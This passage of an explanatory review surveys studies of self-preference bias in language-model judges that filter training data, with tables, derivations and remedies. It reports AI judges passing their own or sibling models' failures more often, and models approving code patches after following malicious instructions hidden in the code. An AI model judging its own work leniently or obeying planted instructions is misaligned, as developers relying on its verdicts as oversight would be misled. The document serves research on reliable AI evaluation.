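A different weakness of the medical results is that some judges helped set the reference labels. GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 1.00 when its votes counted toward the labels. When the researchers rebuilt the labels without OpenAI's models, its ratio rose to 1.26 and GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67. The other judges' ratios barely changed, so the voting doesn't seem to explain the low Llama ratios.

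Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent lack of self-preference on formal instructions also depended on its reasoning setting. Its ratio was 0.98 at the default setting, but between 1.55 and 1.63 when the researchers set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Its accuracy also rose, from 84% to 92%. It caught more failures overall, but improved more on other models' outputs than on its own.

Pombal and colleagues also converted the medical verdicts into benchmark scores out of 100 and subtracted each judge's average leniency. GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points and Gemma 3 4B raised its own by 10.9. Favouritism probably explains only part of the Gemma figure. Gemma 3 4B also lowered GPT-5's score by 12.5 points, which could happen if it had trouble telling strong answers from weak ones and gave them similar marks.

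### What the family ratios contain

Pombal and colleagues define a family ratio in the same way, with siblings' outputs in the numerator and the judge's own outputs excluded. Their published figures don't fit this definition. GPT-oss-120B has one sibling in the study, GPT-5, with 337 failed tests. Its published family ratio on code is 8.95, but 100 false passes would give 8.90 and 101 would give 8.99. Averaging the judge's false-pass rate on GPT-5's outputs with its rate on its own outputs does give 8.95, if GPT-oss-120B passed 134 of GPT-5's failures.

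The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 40 false passes among GPT-oss-120B's 578 failures, which agrees with a separate head-to-head comparison in the paper. The published family ratios therefore appear to include the judge's own outputs. The last column below excludes them, assuming that every judge's ratio was calculated this way.

| Judge | Formal instructions, published | Medical, published | Code, published | Code, siblings only |
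|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.22 | 1.27 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.06 | 0.78 | 1.20 | 1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.11 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.18 | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.4 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.50 | 1.10 | 8.95 | 11.9 |
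| GPT-5 | 1.16 | 1.37 | 11.91 | 3.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.07 | 0.91 | 1.70 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.62 | 1.5 |

The correction matters for some judges. Qwen 3 4B was more than twice as lenient toward its own failures as toward those of unrelated models, but it showed no extra leniency toward its siblings' failures. The two Claude models were about as lenient toward each other as toward themselves. GPT-oss-120B seems to favour GPT-5 more than it favours itself. A more plausible explanation than favouritism is that GPT-5's bugs are harder to spot, and a ratio taken from one judge can't rule that out.

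### Comparing several judges on the same answers

*Who Judges Matters* dealt with this problem by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. It used four families of open models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One judge from each family compared answers from all six pairs of families on 194 prompts, in both presentation orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

A judge gives an answer 1 point for winning in both orders, 0 for losing in both, and half a point if the order changes the winner. The judge's support for a family is the average of the points it gives that family's answers. Every comparison divides one point between two families, so each judge's support for the four families must average 0.5.

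The obvious way to look for bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. By that measure the Qwen judge looks strongly biased and the Yi judge looks neutral:

| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Support from the family's own judge | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| That judge's average support for the other families | 0.460 | 0.501 |
| **Difference within one judge** | **+0.160** | **−0.004** |
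| Average support for the family from the other three judges | 0.544 | 0.421 |
| **Difference on the same answers** | **+0.076** | **+0.076** |

The other three judges also preferred Qwen's answers, so much of the Qwen judge's apparent bias was agreement with them. They rated Yi's answers well below average, so the Yi judge's 0.497 looks neutral but was generous by comparison. Relative to other judges' ratings of the same answers, the Qwen and Yi judges favored their own families by the same amount.

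The algebra is short. Write a judge's support for a family as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

where j is the judge's family and c is the family that wrote the answer. The term b_c is how much better or worse than average family c does with all the judges. The term γ_jc is any extra support from judge j in particular. By construction, the b terms add up to zero across the families, and the γ terms add up to zero for each judge and for each family.

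Now take family f and its own judge. If f's quality term is b, the other three families' terms must average −b/3. Subtracting them gives b + b/3, or 4b/3, and the γ terms work out the same way. The two comparisons are therefore

Within one judge: (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff)

On the same answers: (4/3)γ_ff

The first comparison, unlike the second, includes the family's quality, and its results had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' overall strength.

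After controlling for quality, every judge favored its own family's outputs, by 8.4 percentage points for Gemma, 7.6 for Qwen, 7.6 for Yi and 3.4 for Llama. The average was 6.7 points, and all four effects were statistically significant. In a smaller repeat with the 7B to 9B judges at full numerical precision, the average was 6.6 points, but the Qwen and Llama effects were no longer individually significant.

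The size of the lift depends on the design. Without the Qwen judge, the average lift falls to 3.7 points. Across 72 ways of handling ties and choosing prompts and judge sizes, it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Changing the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs overall and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Those pairs count as ties and can't contribute any family preference, so the main estimate may be low.

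This calculation has no reference label, and a judge might have good reasons to prefer its family's answers more than the other judges do. As a check, two people labelled a sample of pairs without knowing which models wrote them. Adding their verdicts to a statistical model on 248 matching pairs barely changed the family effect. But the two people agreed on only 66.5% of items, so their labels could miss small differences in quality.

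It is also unclear how much of the effect is leniency toward siblings rather than toward a judge's own answers. *Who Judges Matters* says that no judge scored its own answers, but it doesn't state which size of each model wrote them. The large and small judges scored the same fixed set, so if a model of either size wrote the answers, one of the two experiments measured self-preference.

### Applying the same idea to a filter

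In pairwise comparison, all judges hand out the same total support. In a filter, one judge may simply pass more than another, so comparing judges on the same answers requires one more subtraction. The false passes worked out above for OpenAI's two models can illustrate it:

| | GPT-5's failures passed | GPT-oss-120B's failures passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 38.0% | 6.9% |
| GPT-oss-120B as judge | 39.8% | 19.9% |

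Both judges missed many more of GPT-5's failures, which again suggests that those bugs are harder to spot. GPT-oss-120B was more lenient than GPT-5, by 1.8 points on GPT-5's failures and 13.0 points on its own. If the judges differed only in general leniency, these two gaps should be roughly equal. They differ by 11.2 points, so at least one of the models seems to favor its own code.

A team that generates code with GPT-5 wouldn't gain anything by switching to its sibling GPT-oss-120B as the judge, since GPT-oss-120B passes slightly more of GPT-5's failures than GPT-5 does. An unrelated judge might help, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 16.6% of unrelated models' failures on average, and that rate could well be higher for GPT-5's harder bugs.

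### When people supply the reference scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores to separate the judges' bias from the quality of the answers. Nine models answered 596 prompts, which covered questions and news summaries, and then scored all 5,364 answers. Three trained people also scored each answer for qualities such as completeness, correctness and faithfulness to the source. The models' answers and scores date from November 2024.

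The researchers fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

Judge's score = α_j + β_j × human score + γ_j (if the answer is its own) + λ (if the answer is a sibling's)

The first two terms describe how the judge's scores normally relate to human scores. The term γ_j is the extra credit the judge gives its own answers, and λ is the extra credit it gives siblings' answers. In one of the paper's illustrations, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and α is zero. An answer that people rate at 0.5 then gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if it didn't.

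GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all favoured their own answers. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The Llama result came largely from the faithfulness scores, where people saw little difference between the models but Llama gave its own answers unusually low marks. The GPT and Claude judges also gave sibling models higher scores, while the Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

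The effects were small. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own outputs by about 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so a difference of 0.02 can change which model ranks higher. It should matter less when a filter uses a cut-off score, because only answers very close to the cut-off would be accepted or rejected differently.

Noise in the human scores can distort this regression. If people miss part of the quality difference between a strong and a weak model, the regression can count the missing part as the strong model's self-preference and make the weak model appear to underrate itself. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B fit that pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't, because it favoured itself despite being one of the older models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with averages from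 other model judges, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Do newer models still favour themselves?

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked the eight unsigned answers to every question. The measure of bias is

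Answer-rank bias = average place from the other seven judges − place from the answer's own model

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is +2. As in *Who Judges Matters*, this compares different judges on the same answer.

The table below shows the ranking places used to calculate each difference. Each place comes from the share of competing answers that the model ranked below its own. The table also shows the difference in scores, which the judges assigned separately, from 0 to 5.

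| Judge | Own answer's place | Place from other judges | Answer-rank bias | Own score minus other judges' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
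| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The size of this bias didn't follow answer quality in any simple way. GPT-5.6 Sol usually ranked its own answers first or second, while the other judges rated them average. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges also ranked them near the top, so its bias could hardly have been larger than one place. The Qwen judges ranked their own answers near the bottom, only slightly higher than the other judges did.

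The bias appeared again in a second test with 200 simulated consultations, averaging 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

For a filter, the last column is more worrying in some cases and more reassuring in others. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers more than two places higher than other judges did, but gave them lower scores. With a fixed cut-off, it might reject more of its own answers than another judge would. It could still be biased, because it may be even stricter with other models' answers. The score difference combines a judge's general strictness with its treatment of its own work, while the rank difference separates the two.

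Ansari and colleagues also compared judges by family. Judges from the family that wrote an answer placed it 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They point out that this average includes the model that wrote the answer, so it can't isolate siblings by itself. Together with the 1.22 figure, however, it can. Let a be the lift from an answer's own model and s the lift from its sibling, both measured against the six judges from other families. The family figure is the average of the two lifts. The 1.22 figure compares the own model with all seven others, one of which is the sibling:

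(a + s) ÷ 2 = 1.27

a − s ÷ 7 = 1.22

If both published averages weight all answers equally, as the balanced design suggests, the equations give a bias of about 1.4 places toward a judge's own model and 1.2 toward its sibling. Switching from a model to its sibling would therefore remove only a small part of the bias.

The main limitation is that the study has no reference label, because Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review. It therefore measures only how much each judge disagrees with other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, could be correctly crediting something in its own answers that the other seven judges undervalue. This is very unlikely to be true of all eight judges, but it could be true of any one of them.

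### Extracted recipes and agent logs

Two other projects come closer to the everyday work of building a dataset. *LeMat-Synth* (Lederbauer, Betala and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn descriptions of how to make materials into structured records. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 397B each extracted records and judged the results. Experts in materials science also scored the extractions from 1 to 5.

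The researchers report substantial self-preference of 1.28 points for Gemini 3 Flash, which could easily move a record across a cut-off. But the comparison used only 59 extractions divided among four models, and even the judge that agreed best with the experts agreed only weakly (0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked its own extractions first, but the experts and the other three judges also ranked Sonnet's extractions first, so its choice doesn't suggest favouritism. One of those judges, Gemini 3 Flash, ranked them first despite its self-preference.

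In *PADMÉ* (2026), Chang, Mao and Qi created pairs of customer-service logs by telling an agent to behave well, acceptably or badly on a particular criterion, such as friendliness. They labelled the log whose agent was told to behave better as the winner. Two judges, Nemotron Lightning 3.5 and then GPT-oss-120B, discarded pairs if they disagreed with the label. Both judges had also generated some of the logs.

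Developers worry about this kind of overlap, but here the same model wrote both logs in each pair, so a preference for its style shouldn't favor one log over the other. The study therefore shows that a developer can sometimes arrange the task so that self-preference has little effect, but not that these judges are free of it.

The judges still missed many errors. Six people checked 150 pairs drawn from the data before filtering, with three people per pair, and the majority disagreed with 40 of the labels. The first judge kept 18 of those 40 pairs. The second kept 16 of the remaining 18 and also discarded 8 correctly labelled pairs. The share of wrong labels fell from 27% to 15%, almost entirely because of the first judge. Both judges apparently had trouble detecting the same errors, and making them more impartial would not have fixed that.

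The table below lists the main results, including those that show little or no favouritism. The effects are measured in different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

| Study | Judge | Task | Format | Reference label | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pombal and colleagues | GPT-5 | Code | Met or not met | Program | Passed 38.0% of own failures, 1.9% of unrelated ones |
| Pombal and colleagues | Qwen 3 235B | Code | Met or not met | Program | Passed 6.3% of own failures, 7.6% of unrelated ones |
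| Pombal and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | Formal instructions | Met or not met | Program | Passed 98.6% of own failures, 95.8% of unrelated ones |
| Pombal and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | Medical conversations | Met or not met | Vote of five models | Passed 17.0% of own failures, 24.1% of unrelated ones |
| *Who Judges Matters* | Four families from 2024 | Open-ended prompts | Pairwise | None; other judges on the same answers | 3.4 to 8.4 points more support for own family |
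| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Questions and summaries | Score | Human scores | About 0.02 higher for own answers; siblings also favoured |
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Questions and summaries | Score | Human scores | Lower scores for own answers |
| Ansari and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | Medical questions | Ranking of eight | None; other judges on the same answers | Own answers 2.94 places higher |
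| Ansari and colleagues | Qwen 3.8 27B | Medical questions | Ranking of eight | None; other judges on the same answers | Own answers 0.32 places higher |
| Lederbauer and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Extracted recipes | Score | Expert scores for 59 extractions | 1.28 points higher for own extractions |
| Chang and colleagues | Nemotron Lightning 3.5, then GPT-oss-120B | Agent logs | Pairwise | Human majority | Self-preference not measured; 16 of 40 wrong labels kept |

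## Why do judges favour familiar text, and what reduces it?

The right remedy for a lenient judge depends on the cause. Deleting the author's name helps if the judge is responding to the name, but not if the judge makes the same mistakes as the generator. Researchers have tested four explanations for the extra leniency: judges recognise their own writing, they reward text that they find predictable, they react to cues that they are the author, or they make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the text. Several can be true of the same judge.

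### Recognising its own writing

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed a model two summaries of the same news article, one its own. The summaries came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and people. One prompt asked the model which summary was better, and another asked which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

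The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training examples, both models passed 90% accuracy, and the better a version recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. As a control, the researchers trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels. The recognition and preference scores of these copies followed the same linear trend.

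Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. Training may instead have made the models more confident. Both scores are average probabilities that a model assigns to its own summary, so a more confident model's scores move further from 50% on both questions, even if neither answer influences the other. The results for individual pairs were also mixed. On one dataset, training strengthened the correlation between recognising a summary and preferring it for GPT-3.5 (from 0.41 to 0.74) but weakened it for Llama 2 (from 0.73 to 0.58).

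A filter usually shows the judge one example at a time, which makes it harder for the judge to recognise its own text. When Panickssery and colleagues showed models single summaries, only GPT-4 could distinguish its own from others with any reliability, and it labelled almost all of them as not its own, including those it had written.

Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models from 2025 the same question about single outputs. When a judge identified one of its own programs as its own, it was 1.88 times as likely to pass the program's failures as those of unrelated models. When it didn't, the ratio was 0.72. Recognition may not explain this gap, because a judge may tend to claim programs that look right to it, which it is also most likely to pass.

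### Predictable text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a given text:

Perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

If the model gives the tokens that appear a typical probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2, and at 25% it is 4. Models usually have low perplexity on their own output because they generated it by choosing tokens to which they gave a high probability. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B had a median perplexity of 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on those of other models of similar size and 7.04 on human answers.

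Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that self-preference is a preference for predictable text. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people had compared two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but 42.5% of the time when they preferred the opponent's. GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available, so they studied the cause in six small open models from 2023.

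Most of these judges favoured the more predictable answer, and four did so more strongly than people. The researchers then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that didn't. For four of the six judges, authorship made little difference when the gap in perplexity was the same, so they seemed to favour their own answers only as much as equally predictable answers by other models. Later checks found that perplexity also affected the choices of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models more than people's. The comparison by author wasn't possible for these models because the dataset had no human ratings of their own answers.

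*Who Judges Matters* found a similar pattern for model families, using larger models from 2024. The judges' average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from their own family and −1.38 for other text (perplexities of about 2 and 4). Without controlling for predictability, the family coefficient in the regression was 0.299, meaning that an answer had about 35% better odds with a judge from its own family. Controlling for it reduced the coefficient by 61% to 0.116, or about 12% better odds, which was still statistically significant.

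The regression can't show whether the judge rewards predictability itself or something correlated with it. It therefore doesn't establish that predictability causes 61% of family preference, and the paper doesn't claim that it does. A text's predictability depends on everything that makes it resemble what the judge would have written, including its phrasing, layout, facts and mistakes. If the judge and a sibling model have learned the same false claim, that claim will also be predictable to the judge.

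Pombal and colleagues found less support for this explanation. Among the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failures on code, but only 1.03 times as likely on medical conversations. This comparison only roughly matches outputs on predictability, since a judge's own outputs may be the most predictable within that quarter, but predictability doesn't seem to explain all of the leniency on code.

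### Rewriting the answers

A better test is to change the text and see whether the verdict changes. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* with five judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. The judges compared pairs of answers, each with a short explanation, to reading-comprehension questions. The researchers focused on pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

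In the first experiment, another model replaced two words in each judge's answer with synonyms. This made the judges worse at recognising their own answers and less likely to choose them. A drop in quality seems unlikely to explain this, because other judges' verdicts on the same altered answers changed much less, and people who reviewed 500 examples found the two versions equal in quality. The result supports both recognition and predictability as explanations, because replacing words with less likely ones affects both.

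Next, each judge paraphrased its opponent's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Mahbub and Feng expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose, as did recognition. They concluded that when the styles match, a judge picks the answer it agrees with. Alternatively, a judge that had got the question wrong may have spoiled some of the opponent's correct reasoning while paraphrasing it.

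They also swapped the justifications, so each model's answer came with one written by the other model. The three larger judges picked the opponent's correct answer more often when they had written its justification themselves. For these judges, familiar writing sometimes outweighed agreement with the answer. The two smaller judges instead favoured their own wrong answers more often when the opponent had written the justification.

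Ordinary mistakes account for some of the apparent self-preference in this experiment, as the rerun by Roytburg and colleagues showed.

### Cues about authorship

Some experiments keep the text the same and change what the judge is told about its author. Chae and colleagues did this with ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model selected 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, so there was no writing style to recognise. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its selections 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. But judges showed no overall self-preference when the selections were unlabelled, though individual judges varied considerably.

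The researchers then labelled some selections "your own selection" and others "another language model", sometimes falsely. On a scale from 1 to 7, scores averaged about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, regardless of who had made the selection. Scores for unlabelled selections fell between the two. All ten judges gave higher scores with the "own" label.

A cue can also come from where the text appears in a conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. A model wrote a code patch or took an action, then rated that work for correctness or risk. It gave the rating either in the same conversation, where the work appeared as its own earlier response, or in a new one, where the work appeared as material from a user.

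Models rated work more leniently when they continued the same conversation than when they started a new one. On code correctness, the chance that a working patch got a higher rating than a broken one fell from 99% in a new conversation to 92% in the next turn and 89% in the same response. In another test, models became five times as likely to approve a patch after following malicious instructions hidden in the code. The effect was strongest for work that the model had just produced, and small or absent when the researchers inserted someone else's work instead. Telling the model that it was the author had very little effect.

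That last result seems to conflict with the story experiment, but the tasks may explain the difference. A label may have more influence when the judge has little other evidence, and a judge has less evidence for rating the appeal of story ingredients than for rating code, which can be right or wrong.

In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, by contrast, revealing the author reduced the bias. The same judges ranked the answers to 200 questions again with all eight models named. The average bias fell from 1.24 to 1.15 places (about 8%), but Claude Opus 5 was the only judge whose own bias clearly fell. The labels gave model names rather than saying "yours", so a judge that doesn't connect its name with itself would have had no cue that an answer was its own. In any case, nearly all the bias was already there when the names were hidden.

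### Making the same mistakes

A judge can accept a sibling's wrong answer without recognising or liking the text, if it would have given the same answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how alike two models' mistakes are. It is called CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

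Observed agreement is how often two models give the same answer to multiple-choice questions, taking into account the probability that each assigns to each option. Chance agreement is the level expected if their mistakes were unrelated. For models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with k options, it is

a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) ÷ (k − 1)

The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers questions where they happen to choose the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree only as often as expected from their accuracies, and 1 means complete agreement.

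Here is an invented example. A generator and a judge each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, with five options per question, and the judge accepts any answer that matches its own. The generator makes 20 mistakes in both cases:

| | Unrelated mistakes | Similar mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 74 |
| Same wrong answer | 1 | 12 |
| Total agreement | 65 | 86 |
| CAPA | 0 | 0.6 |
| False-pass rate | 5% | 60% |

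The judge is equally accurate in both columns, but it accepts 12 times as many of the generator's wrong answers when the two models make similar mistakes. A developer couldn't detect this from the judge's benchmark score alone.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges from 2024 mark answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure how similar each judge was to the models it marked. Judges gave higher marks to more similar models, and the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%.

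The pattern also appeared between models from different families. A judge without an answer key has to rely on what it knows, so it could produce this result without any favouritism, simply by accepting mistakes it would also make. Goel and colleagues also report that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their data come from models released by early 2025, and the trend may not have continued since. If it has, a stronger judge could be more accurate on average than the one it replaces but share more of the generator's blind spots.

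### Hiding the author

The simplest remedies remove cues about who wrote the text. A pipeline can easily delete phrases such as "your own answer", although the medical study suggests that hiding model names does little by itself. It should also run the judge in a new conversation. This matters especially for agent logs, where a developer might be tempted to ask the agent at the end of a task whether it did well.

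Rewording text before the judge sees it could reduce the bias from both recognition and predictability. A developer could give the judge a slightly altered copy and still train the student on the original. But Mahbub and Feng tested rewording only on pairs of answers, so it is unclear how well it works when the judge sees one example at a time. The judge should not do the rewording itself, because that made the bias worse in their paraphrasing experiment.

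Clearer criteria don't reliably solve the problem. Ansari and colleagues found a bias of 1.26 places when judges ranked answers without scoring criteria, about the same as with them. The type of criterion does seem to matter. In the medical conversations Pombal and colleagues studied, judges favoured their own answers more on criteria that described faults and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals, and less on instruction-following. This suggests writing criteria as requirements rather than faults where possible, though the study didn't test whether this reduces the bias.

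### Choosing an unrelated judge

Using a judge from a different model family avoids the favouritism that judges show towards other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, changing the mix of families on a judging panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced panel.

Model families are only a rough guide to whether two models make similar mistakes. A developer can check directly by having the generator answer questions with known answers, then giving its wrong answers to each candidate judge. The judge that accepts the fewest is usually the better filter, provided that it doesn't also reject too many correct answers. This test works even if the developer doesn't know how the models are related, and it covers wrong answers accepted through either favouritism or shared mistakes.

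### Using several judges

Pombal and colleagues formed a committee from the largest judge in each of their five families and had it decide by majority vote. The table compares each model's self-preference ratio when it judges alone with the committee's ratio for that model's outputs.

| Model that wrote the output | Code, alone | Code, committee | Formal instructions, alone | Formal instructions, committee |
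|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

On code, the ratio fell significantly for every model except Qwen 3 235B. On formal instructions, no change was statistically significant, but the committee was at least as accurate as its members, so it may still be worth using.

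GPT-5's own vote can't fully explain its remaining ratio of 4.18, because an output needs three votes to pass. At least two other judges must have missed each failure that got through, so some of GPT-5's bugs must be hard for several model families to spot. The low ratios for Gemma and Llama fit this explanation, since the committee caught their failures more easily than those of other models.

To measure shared errors, Pombal and colleagues looked at code tests that every generator had failed. The correct verdict was always "not met", so agreement beyond chance had to come from judges wrongly passing the same failures. Agreement was 0.154 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On formal instructions it was 0.308, but that figure comes from only 60 outputs.

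Even moderate overlap in judges' mistakes limits how much a committee can reduce errors. If five judges each accept 30% of bad examples and their mistakes are independent, a majority accepts only 16%. If all five instead accept the same 20% of bad examples and make independent mistakes on the rest, so that each still accepts 30% overall, the majority accepts 21%. Adding more judges that also accept those same examples cannot reduce the rate below 20%.

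Pombal and colleagues attribute the committee's success mainly to having accurate members, and to a lesser extent to having several families, but their regression doesn't support this. It covers 2,497 possible committees, but it predicts the average self-preference of the individual members, not the self-preference of their combined vote. Its coefficient for accuracy is also positive, which means that the members' average self-preference was higher in committees with more accurate members. The analysis therefore leaves it unclear which judges a developer should combine.

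They also used agreement between judges to find unreliable criteria. When they removed criteria on which their twelve judges often disagreed, average self-preference on formal instructions fell. A developer could do the same, but the filter would no longer check those requirements. The developer could instead have people judge those cases. An agreement threshold also can't catch a mistake that all the judges share.

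### Does longer reasoning help?

Results conflict on whether more reasoning reduces self-preference. Khullar and colleagues found no consistent reduction when they gave models more room to reason before rating their own actions, though the bias did weaken in some cases. They suggest that long reasoning may make the earlier action seem less like the model's own. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's self-preference ratio rose when they set its reasoning effort explicitly. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high, but these estimates were so uncertain that none was clearly different from 1.

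Roytburg and colleagues also tested step-by-step reasoning on mathematics problems, using five judges from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. After subtracting votes for other models' wrong answers, they still found significant self-preference of 8 to 19 points in the three Qwen judges.

A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean a worse filter. The settings that raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio also raised its overall accuracy. But accuracy can rise because a judge accepts fewer bad outputs or because it rejects fewer good ones, so a developer would have to measure the false-pass rate at each setting.

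### Training the judge on human writing

Schaffelder and Gatt changed the judge itself, which is more expensive. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on a general set of questions, with answers written by people, one model or several models. The copies then compared news summaries by the original Llama model, other models and people. The bias score is the average preference for Llama's summaries minus the average preference for the others, so 0 means no preference.

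| Source of the training answers | 8B judge | 70B judge |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| One model | 0.193 | 0.122 to 0.179 |
| Several models | 0.159 | 0.115 to 0.126 |
| People | −0.013 | 0.060 |

The ranges for the 70B judge cover training data from models of different sizes. Training on human answers reduced the bias most in both judges, but the 8B judge's near-zero score may not mean it judged more fairly. It picked summaries from every source about half the time, as a judge choosing at random would. The 70B result is more convincing because that judge still strongly preferred model-written summaries to human ones, so it wasn't choosing at random.

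Training changed how the judges write, but the test used summaries by the original Llama models. It therefore shows that a retrained judge is less partial to the model it came from, but doesn't show whether it would be impartial toward its own new outputs. That may be enough for filtering, since a team could generate data with the original model and judge it with the retrained copy. The scores also don't correct for the quality of the summaries. Separately, training on human answers weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests.

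### When every judge shares the mistake

Most of these remedies change how a judge responds to an author or a style, so they can't help with a wrong answer that the judge would also have given. Hiding names, starting a new conversation or changing a few words leaves the mistake in place. Training on general human writing may change which styles a judge favours without supplying the fact it lacks.

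An unrelated judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Committees and agreement thresholds have the same limit, and a unanimous vote can look like stronger evidence than it is. If every judge marks the same false claim as correct, the examples containing it will pass with full agreement, while correct examples that contradict it may be rejected.

The judge then needs information it doesn't already have, such as a test result, a reliable source passage, a known answer or an expert's verdict. In the small mathematics test from 2023, giving GPT-4 a reference solution prevented most of its false passes.

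## How many bad examples does an automated filter leave?

Three numbers determine how much of the accepted data is bad: the share of candidates that were bad before filtering (p), the judge's false-pass rate (b) and the share of good examples that the judge keeps (g). A fraction pb of all candidates is bad and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)g is good and accepted. Residual contamination, r, is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two:

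r = pb ÷ (pb + (1 − p)g)

If 10% of 100,000 examples are bad and a judge keeps 90% of the good ones, it accepts 81,000 good examples. If it also accepts 10% of the bad ones, 1,000 bad examples remain among 82,000, or 1.2%. If leniency toward the generator makes it accept 15% of the bad ones, 1,500 remain among 82,500, or 1.8%.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of bad examples for each good one:

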